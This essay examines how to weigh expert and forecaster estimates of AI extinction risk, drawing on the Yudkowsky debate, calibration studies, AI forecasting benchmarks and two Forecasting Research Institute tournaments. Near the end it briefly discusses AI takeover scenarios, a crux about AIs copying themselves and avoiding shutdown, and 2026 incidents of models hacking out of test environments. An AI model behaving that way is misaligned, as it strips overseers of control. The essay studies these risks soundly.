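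Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by qualified assessors, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers use a very similar list.

Hubinger's 10% does well on some of these tests and poorly on others. He has published detailed arguments, but not for the step from catastrophe to extinction. Geoffrey Hinton gives a similar figure, which adds support only to the extent that the two reached their figures independently. Hubinger's job suggests that other specialists rate his knowledge of AI highly. His employer might prefer a lower number, although alarming claims can make a company's products seem powerful. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. These checks support taking him seriously,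 but they can't show whether the right figure is 3% or 10%.

### The argument over Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky published an essay in 2022 that treated death from misaligned AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel accepted that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but asked how much they should worry simply because Yudkowsky did. He collected several overconfident predictions, and said openly that he had cherry-picked them:

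- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he made the prediction about a small team with little computing power. AI systems do now help to build better ones, but companies have got this far by using enormous amounts of computing power and data.

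Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel himself estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century to be in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments. He argued that anyone who develops new ideas will make some mistakes, and that more cautious people often avoid mistakes only because they never make big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. He thought deferring was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

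Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may not be a good source of probabilities, and that people who already took AI risk seriously needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. After the debate, he conceded that he hadn't shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's experience and early insights, and that he could have presented those mistakes simply as evidence about reliability. He still thought they suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

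Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, explained why the exact number can matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing extinction from a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it makes a lasting difference in more than half of cases. Switching between these estimates would change how much a funder values that work by a factor of several thousand.

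### Following advice instead of probabilities

Ngo argued in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) that people make mistakes when they average opinions one question at a time. In his example, a student is considering applying to MIT. One adviser thinks she would probably get in but hate it, and another thinks she would probably be rejected but would love it there. Suppose the first gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy if she does, while the second says 10% and 90%. Each adviser then gives her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. But if she averages their answers to each question, she gets 50% for both and concludes that she has a 25% chance of getting in and being happy.

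Ngo recommends that she ask each adviser what to do, then combine their recommendations. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview gets votes according to how useful its past advice has been, and those votes go toward the decisions that matter most under that worldview. An overconfident thinker can do well under this system, because someone who says 90% when they should say 45% may still rank the options correctly.

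The MIT example doesn't prove that people should stop using probabilities, because the student's mistake was to ignore the connection between the two questions. If she thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right about everything, ordinary probability gives her 9%. *Ingroup deference* makes this point in reply to a similar argument, using an object that might be a treasure chest or a boulder. Both the chance of digging it up and the reward depend on which it is, and ordinary probabilities can account for both.

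Somebody also has to decide how many votes each worldview gets. Shah notes that cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the budget. Ngo acknowledges that advice is harder to grade than predictions, because people follow only some of the advice they get and see few of the results. He also admits that good bargaining requires the worldviews to understand each other, which is the work he hoped to avoid. But he thinks people find negotiation natural enough to manage simple cases.

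If two worldviews imply opposite actions, there may be no compromise. Ngo thinks this is rare in practice, because people can usually split a budget or find a third option. That seems right for research grants, but less so for a government that must either allow a dangerous training run or stop it.

His approach also gives people little reason to act on a bare estimate. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25% and runs an AI company, while someone else with the same estimate might want to shut every AI company down. To follow an expert's advice, a listener has to know what the expert recommends, and the estimate doesn't include that.

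### Counting the same opinion twice

Deferring can also mislead people who hear your estimate later. Suppose Ana and Ben study the same evidence, and Ana puts the risk at 50% and Ben puts it at 2%. Ana respects Ben, so she moves to the average, 26%, and reports that figure, while Ben reports 2%. Carla hears both reports, doesn't know that Ana has already deferred, and averages them to get 14%. She has given Ben's reading three quarters of the weight instead of half. If Ana and Ben had both deferred before reporting, Carla would have got the right average, but might have mistaken their identical answers for two independent findings.

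The usual remedy is to say which kind of opinion you are giving. *Independent impressions* defines an *independent impression* as what someone would believe without taking into account what other people believe. It can include other people's arguments, but not the fact that they accept them. An *all-things-considered view* also takes into account what other people believe. The post recommends keeping track of both, saying which one you are reporting, and using the all-things-considered view to make decisions. Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more useful to publish, because other people can then combine it with their own.

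Some readers of *Independent impressions* doubted that people could keep their independent impressions separate for long from beliefs that take other people's views into account. One also argued that researchers should sometimes act on their independent impressions, because if everyone followed the same consensus, they might neglect less popular possibilities. The author replied that a community can deliberately spread its efforts over several possibilities, and that people should also consider what they are good at.

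People who publish estimates of AI risk rarely say whether they adjusted them for other people's opinions. Hubinger's 10% was his personal estimate, but he could have adjusted it to allow for his colleagues' views. If five colleagues adjust their estimates toward one another's before sharing them, someone who averages the five is relying on fewer than five independent judgments. To get independent judgments, that person would have to ask each colleague what they thought before they heard from the others.

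## When does a track record justify trusting an unexplained estimate?

Some expert judgments deserve trust even without an explanation. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a baby has an infection before any blood test shows it, and when researchers first asked them how, many couldn't say. A parent would be foolish to wait for an explanation before trusting them. A stock picker may feel just as sure about a share without being able to say why, but that confidence is very weak evidence of how the share will perform.

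Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to explain the difference. Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein had studied nurses and firefighters whose quick decisions were usually good. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues people notice predict what happens next, and people must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

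A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players often lose, but the best moves win money over many hands. The stock market, by contrast, offers few cues about future prices because, as *Expertise* explains, share prices should already reflect what the public knows. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the two conditions are linked, because experience can give people accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

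Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had an excellent record of predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was causing the disease he predicted.

### Weather forecasters and clinicians

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Similar weather patterns recur, and forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a study of more than 17,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago. When the forecasters said 30%, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was nearly as close for other probabilities. A listener can use these forecasters' estimates without knowing the reasoning behind them.

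Clinicians who predict how a patient will fare over months or years have a harder task, because they often never learn the outcome. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with simple statistical formulas. In one of them, 14 counselors predicted the grades of college freshmen after interviewing each student and reading test scores and a personal statement. A formula that used only high school grades and one aptitude test beat 11 of the 14. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one of the studies.

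William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians in 2000, using 136 studies of human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. The remaining studies were close to a tie, so the clinicians' predictions were still useful, but a patient with access to a good formula would usually do better to trust it. Nobody has a formula of this kind for extinction from AI, because there are no past outcomes to fit it to.

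A person can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for one task but not another. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues find out fairly quickly whether a training method makes a model misbehave. When larger models kept behaving like predictors, he used that feedback to lower his estimate of the danger from pre-training. But he has had no feedback on how often a misaligned AI kills everyone. His intuitions about model behavior therefore deserve more trust than his intuition about extinction, and the 10% figure combines the two.

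### Political forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made it hard to know what "expert" meant. Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

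In the results Tetlock published in 2005, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain didn't. The experts learned little from their mistakes, because many of the questions took years to resolve and those who turned out wrong often told Tetlock that they had nearly been right or had only got the timing wrong.

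A bad record like this one is still useful. A listener who knew about it could have treated "impossible" from one of these experts as meaning about a 15% chance.

Tetlock's later work gave forecasters the feedback that his experts had lacked. He helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants about 199 events over two years. The questions had clear answers and deadlines, and participants could see their scores. Some people did consistently better than others, which is strong evidence of skill rather than luck. The better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability and working in a team also helped. Participants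 were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 if they had both training and a team. The project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters".

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that the evidence is much weaker than it sounds for the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The figure compares the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with the prices on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened and the price served as a probability. That market had little trading, which makes prices less accurate. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 30% therefore probably came from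 how each side combined its forecasts, and the comparison doesn't show that a superforecaster beats a specialist on the specialist's own subject.

Some intelligence analysts also have very good records. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored the forecasts that a Canadian unit made in its ordinary reports over about six years. The analysts expressed probabilities in words that stood for numbers. In an example Mandel gave in Policy Options, they wrote that two countries were "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, to decide on an offensive war within six months. Across 1,514 forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found very good calibration and very good discrimination, meaning that the analysts gave much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the analysts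 were slightly underconfident, and Mandel suggested that agencies could correct for this by moving the analysts' probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

Forecasters can score well by answering easy questions, since most pairs of countries don't go to war in any given six months. A follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no evidence that this explained the analysts' accuracy. They did just as well, for instance, on the judgments that their reports presented as most important. But only 2,013 of the forecasts used words that the researchers could turn into probabilities, so the accuracy of the other 1,609 is unknown.

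The Canadian analysts' track record is good enough to justify trusting them when they call a war in the next six months "very unlikely" without explaining why. But that record depends heavily on forecasts like "1 in 10", so it gives little evidence of whether they could tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one.

### Can a record reveal someone who exaggerates rare risks?

Suppose forecaster A gives a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, forecaster B gives one in a million, and A has the better track record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that A's record is no reason to prefer A's estimate. They claim that A may be better at everyday questions while exaggerating rare risks by a factor of thousands, and that no scoring rule adequately penalizes this error.

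They support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each forecast a set of events whose true probabilities, which both forecasters know, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but by their calculation F would need about 10⁸ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or 10¹² under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that nobody could detect G's habit from a track record.

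These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Both would report the true probability on 99% of either set, but luck on those questions affects their scores far more than G's habit does. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on that 99%, so the luck there cancels out.

To see how much difference this makes under the logarithmic score, let *p* be an event's true probability and let *e* be G's floor, which is 0.01. When *p* is below *e*, F's expected advantage on the question is

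p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≈ p ln(p/e) + e − p

If the true risk is 0.5%, for example, F gains about 0.005 when the event doesn't happen and loses about 0.69 when it does, so the average gain is about 0.0015.

The average of this advantage over all values of *p* from 0 to *e* is *e*/4. Only a fraction *e* of the questions have a true probability that low, so F's average advantage across all questions is *e*²/4. The variance of the advantage is also about *e*²/4, and nearly all of it comes from the few occasions when an unlikely event happens. After *N* questions, F should therefore lead by about *Ne*²/4, give or take a standard deviation of (*e*/2)√*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead equals *z* = 1.645 standard deviations, which happens at

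N = 4z²/e² ≈ 110,000

If every question has a true probability below 1%, the mean and variance are both about *e*/4, and the number falls to

N = 4z²/e ≈ 1,100

The same steps work for the Brier score. F's average advantage is then *e*³/3 and its variance is about *e*⁴/3, so the formulas become 3*z*²/*e*² and 3*z*²/*e*.

| Questions needed for F to have a 95% chance of leading | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
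|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figures) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are about right for the test they describe, or if anything, too low. But a fairer test, which uses the Brier score, needs less than a billionth as many questions.

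The smaller numbers rely on a normal approximation, which treats F's total lead as following a bell curve. This is rough because we would expect only five or six of the 1,100 unlikely events to happen, and each one reduces F's lead a lot. A more exact calculation gives F about a 93% chance of leading after 1,100 questions, rather than 95%. F could also be ahead by chance, and it would take about four times as many questions to give F a 95% chance of a statistically significant lead.

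A forecaster who exaggerates more is easier to catch. Suppose A gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Forecaster B, who calls events one-in-a-million, is much harder to check. It would take about 300,000 forecasts to show that these events don't really happen ten times as often as B says.

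The logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They suggest that an uncertain forecaster should therefore report the higher end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is also the probability they should use when deciding whether to buy insurance. That estimate is close to the high end because the average is, not because the scoring rule inflates it.

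### What a good record leaves open

The best part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which doesn't depend on these calculations, is that skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to a very different kind. They imagine someone with a brilliant record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast. Likewise, someone could pass the test with 1,100 rare events by learning how often bridges collapse and outsiders win horse races, and still know nothing about AI.

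Forecasting skill does carry over to some extent from one subject to another. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did well on questions about many different countries, and habits such as open-mindedness and careful use of probability should help with almost any question. But those questions all concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections and wars, and could be settled within months. In a tournament on existential risk, described in the next section, people's accuracy on short-run questions was only weakly related to whether they thought the long-run risk was high or low.

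Forecasts of AI progress should be a closer match for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record on AI milestones would be real evidence of skill at predicting more of them. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, despite their success in geopolitics, had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

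Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for answers with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In some tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but point out that the method works only if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth. If nobody has good evidence about a risk, forecasters may score best by guessing a number that everyone has already seen, such as the median from the last tournament.

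Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to rely on any of these estimates, they would choose trained forecasters' estimates over AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters did better. Leech and Yagudin's review makes that reason weaker than it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, which would apply even if a forecaster had a perfect record.

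A bad record on similar questions should count for more than a good record on different ones. Someone's repeated overconfidence about AI over five years is a reason to discount what they say about the next fifty. Good calibration about elections rules out some common faults, such as calling things certain too often, but doesn't show that a forecaster knows which risks from AI are real.

### AI forecasting systems

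Few people will ever answer 1,100 questions about rare events, but an AI system could do it in days. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) described trying a FutureSearch system in which a program guides a language model through research and forecasting. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At $8 each, 1,100 forecasts would cost less than $9,000.

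The accuracy of these systems became disputed in 2026, and much of the argument concerned ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In their October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model.

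By July 2026 the accuracy gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI came closest overall and ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, because a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

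Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Superforecasters worked mostly alone in that round and had little chance to update their forecasts, although much of their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. The AI systems had kept improving since then and had answered different questions, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with the human scores. Earlier in the year, some superforecasters had also warned that with so many AI systems taking the test, one would eventually beat the human score by luck, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports. The institute acknowledged that its adjustment was becoming less reliable and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

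Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices. The test shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices the forecasters had seen. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On the benchmark's 100-point index, always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models typically scored about 52 without seeing the price and 68 after seeing it. They would have scored 71 by submitting the price unchanged.

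A forecast that merely copies the market price has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who already knows that price, so a system can score well and still give that person no new information. Of the 527, only the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close to showing that they had improved on the price. Dominus calculated that luck alone could have produced about two such results, but luck is a less likely explanation because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. The superforecasters' result also depends on just 57 market questions.

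Good Judgment preferred a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning and did about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. Before a rate cut in September 2025, for example, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. One success like this is weak evidence, because the market expected the cut too, and a forecast of 100% would have received an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if it had been wrong. Their longer record on interest rates, which Good Judgment says has consistently beaten the market, would be better evidence.

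Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a cleaner comparison by giving the same new questions to teams of its best human forecasters and the ten best AI systems, and hiding the humans' answers from the AI. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the AI team gave to what happened and the probability the human team gave. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results up to the spring, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest on 1 December.

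| Season | AI team's score against humans | AI team's typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to the humans' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 99.7% |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The best individual humans may still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every AI system in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, on 20 August. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind. Together, these results put the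 best AI systems about level with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

### How far the AI systems' skill extends

The main question in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) is how quickly AI systems' forecasting skill fades on less familiar questions. These include conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

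Questions about cause and effect are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. For instance, voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already weak, so a crash after their victory wouldn't show that they caused it. The institute's researchers are looking for a way to test such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which they can't do with real events. Nobody yet knows whether skill at forecasting in the game would carry over to real politics.

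Forecasters' track record is also weak on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts as a miss. One miss proves little, since well-calibrated forecasters should be wrong on one in twenty forecasts made at 5%, but he says they have underestimated AI every year.

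Alexander had already run into this problem with a question he cared about. In July he asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers were doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that was putting much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he admitted to an "uh oh" moment. He kept hoping, though, reasoning that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, and that AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He conceded that this was "a bad look", because he had worried in the same essay that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts, and had rejected them himself the first time they seriously challenged his views.

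His excuse is partly right, because the question combines diplomacy, where forecasters have a long record of success, with AI progress, where they have often been too cautious. For example, a hypothetical system could reach 1% by multiplying a 10% chance that AI would soon frighten both governments into serious talks by a 10% chance that such talks would produce the treaty. Someone who trusted the system on diplomacy but put the first chance at 50% should then estimate 5%. Alexander reports only the real systems' totals, which don't show which part of the estimate to correct. The agreement between the two systems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may use similar language models and the same sources.

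But Alexander decided that the question was out of range only after seeing the answers. If the systems' forecasts had been 40%, he might well have quoted them. A listener can guard against this by deciding which questions a forecaster's record covers before asking for the forecast.

Alexander's movement couldn't have decided whether to go on from a 1% estimate alone, even a perfectly calibrated one. De Neufville points out that people making decisions need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A campaign that could raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 3% might be worth a great deal of money, while one that couldn't change the odds would be worth nothing even if the chance were 40%.

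## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree about AI risk, and who has been right so far?

Superforecasters have usually given much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than AI experts have. The experts have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately, but this is weaker evidence about extinction risk than it seems, because the two groups disagree mostly about other things.

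### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and about half were experts, though published counts of the split differ slightly. Some of the experts were well-published AI researchers. Others studied nuclear weapons, biology or climate, or worked at think tanks on threats to humanity in general.

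Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team saw another team's reasoning. The organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for rationales that helped other people forecast better. For the long-run questions, they used reciprocal scoring.

| Median estimate for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
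|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The two groups were closer on catastrophes in general. Experts from all subjects gave a 20% chance that something would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%.

Neither group was unanimous about AI. One participant put the chance of extinction at 22%, while the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.088%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side toward the other, whereas the ideal reasoners in Aumann's agreement theorem would have reached the same estimate.

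Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought people were underrating AI, found that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One of them thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to mathematical work on causation, which helped, but he suspected the forecaster had other doubts they never got around to discussing.

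Some participants blamed the tournament itself. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another remembered a forecaster who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

The 3% figure also may not have been typical of AI experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Four of the seven earlier risk estimates listed in the background reading on AI were exactly 5%, which may have pulled forecasts toward that figure. But superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower numbers.

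People's answers can depend heavily on a question's wording. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts and superforecasters have probably thought harder about small probabilities than most people, but the gap between their estimates of 3% and 0.38% is tiny by comparison.

### Eight more weeks of argument

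The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

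Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
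| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. The most worried skeptic's final estimate was 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group. It was also 20,000 times the least worried skeptic's estimate, a much larger ratio than the one between the two groups' medians.

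Estimates changed little, and some of the change was a response to the news. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because the public and governments had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

The participants had plenty of time to understand each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each had regular one-on-one calls with someone from the other side, and the skeptics also questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. In a final survey, both groups could describe most of the other's best arguments. The concerned group knew, for example, that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and wanted real examples of dangerous AI. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard and that AI had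 improved faster than forecasters expected.

When the skeptics summarized the case for worry, they left out one argument made by members of the concerned group, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics thought extinction was the outcome that needed a long series of unlikely steps, and several members of the concerned group described the skeptics' view the same way. Whether a catastrophe looks improbable depends a good deal on which outcome a person treats as the default.

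The groups still disagreed when the researchers asked about a less deadly catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 60% of people within five years. The median skeptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%, so skeptics were not merely doubting that AI would kill the last few survivors. The definition of catastrophe could also have kept the groups apart, because AI might take control of the world without killing nearly everyone. One reader who expected such takeovers thought that only about a quarter of them would meet the definition.

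### Searching for cruxes

Both sides might understand the arguments and still disagree about what would happen next, so the researchers looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the best 33 into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

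For each possible crux C, participants gave its probability and then estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, U, if C happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number from the ordinary rules of probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks C has a 20% chance of happening. This person would lower their estimate to 6.2% if C happened, so they must raise it to 29.7% if C doesn't happen to keep the probability-weighted average at 25%.

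The researchers scored each crux in two ways. Its *value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. They compared this with the value of an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. In the example, the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle under the logarithmic score. At least half of the people in each group had a crux worth at least 5% to 10% as much as the oracle. A crux's *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people.

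One of the best cruxes on that second measure was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Percentage points understate the effect of this finding. Skeptics gave it only about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, so they would regard the finding as strong evidence. It barely narrows the expected gap because they thought it so unlikely, and because 1% is still far from 20%. The rules of probability also limit how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A person who starts at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up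 at 1% or higher.

The skeptics had said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 incidents, in which models hacked their way out of test environments, are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. But breaking into a company's computers is still much easier than surviving a determined attempt to shut the AI down.

The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. AI's economic effects over the next few years and many measures of its abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several cruxes came true together, which could narrow the disagreement more than any one of them would alone.

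Both groups also expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. If so, each group's confidence already depends partly on deference, and its 11 estimates aren't fully independent.

### Different pictures of the future

Skeptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

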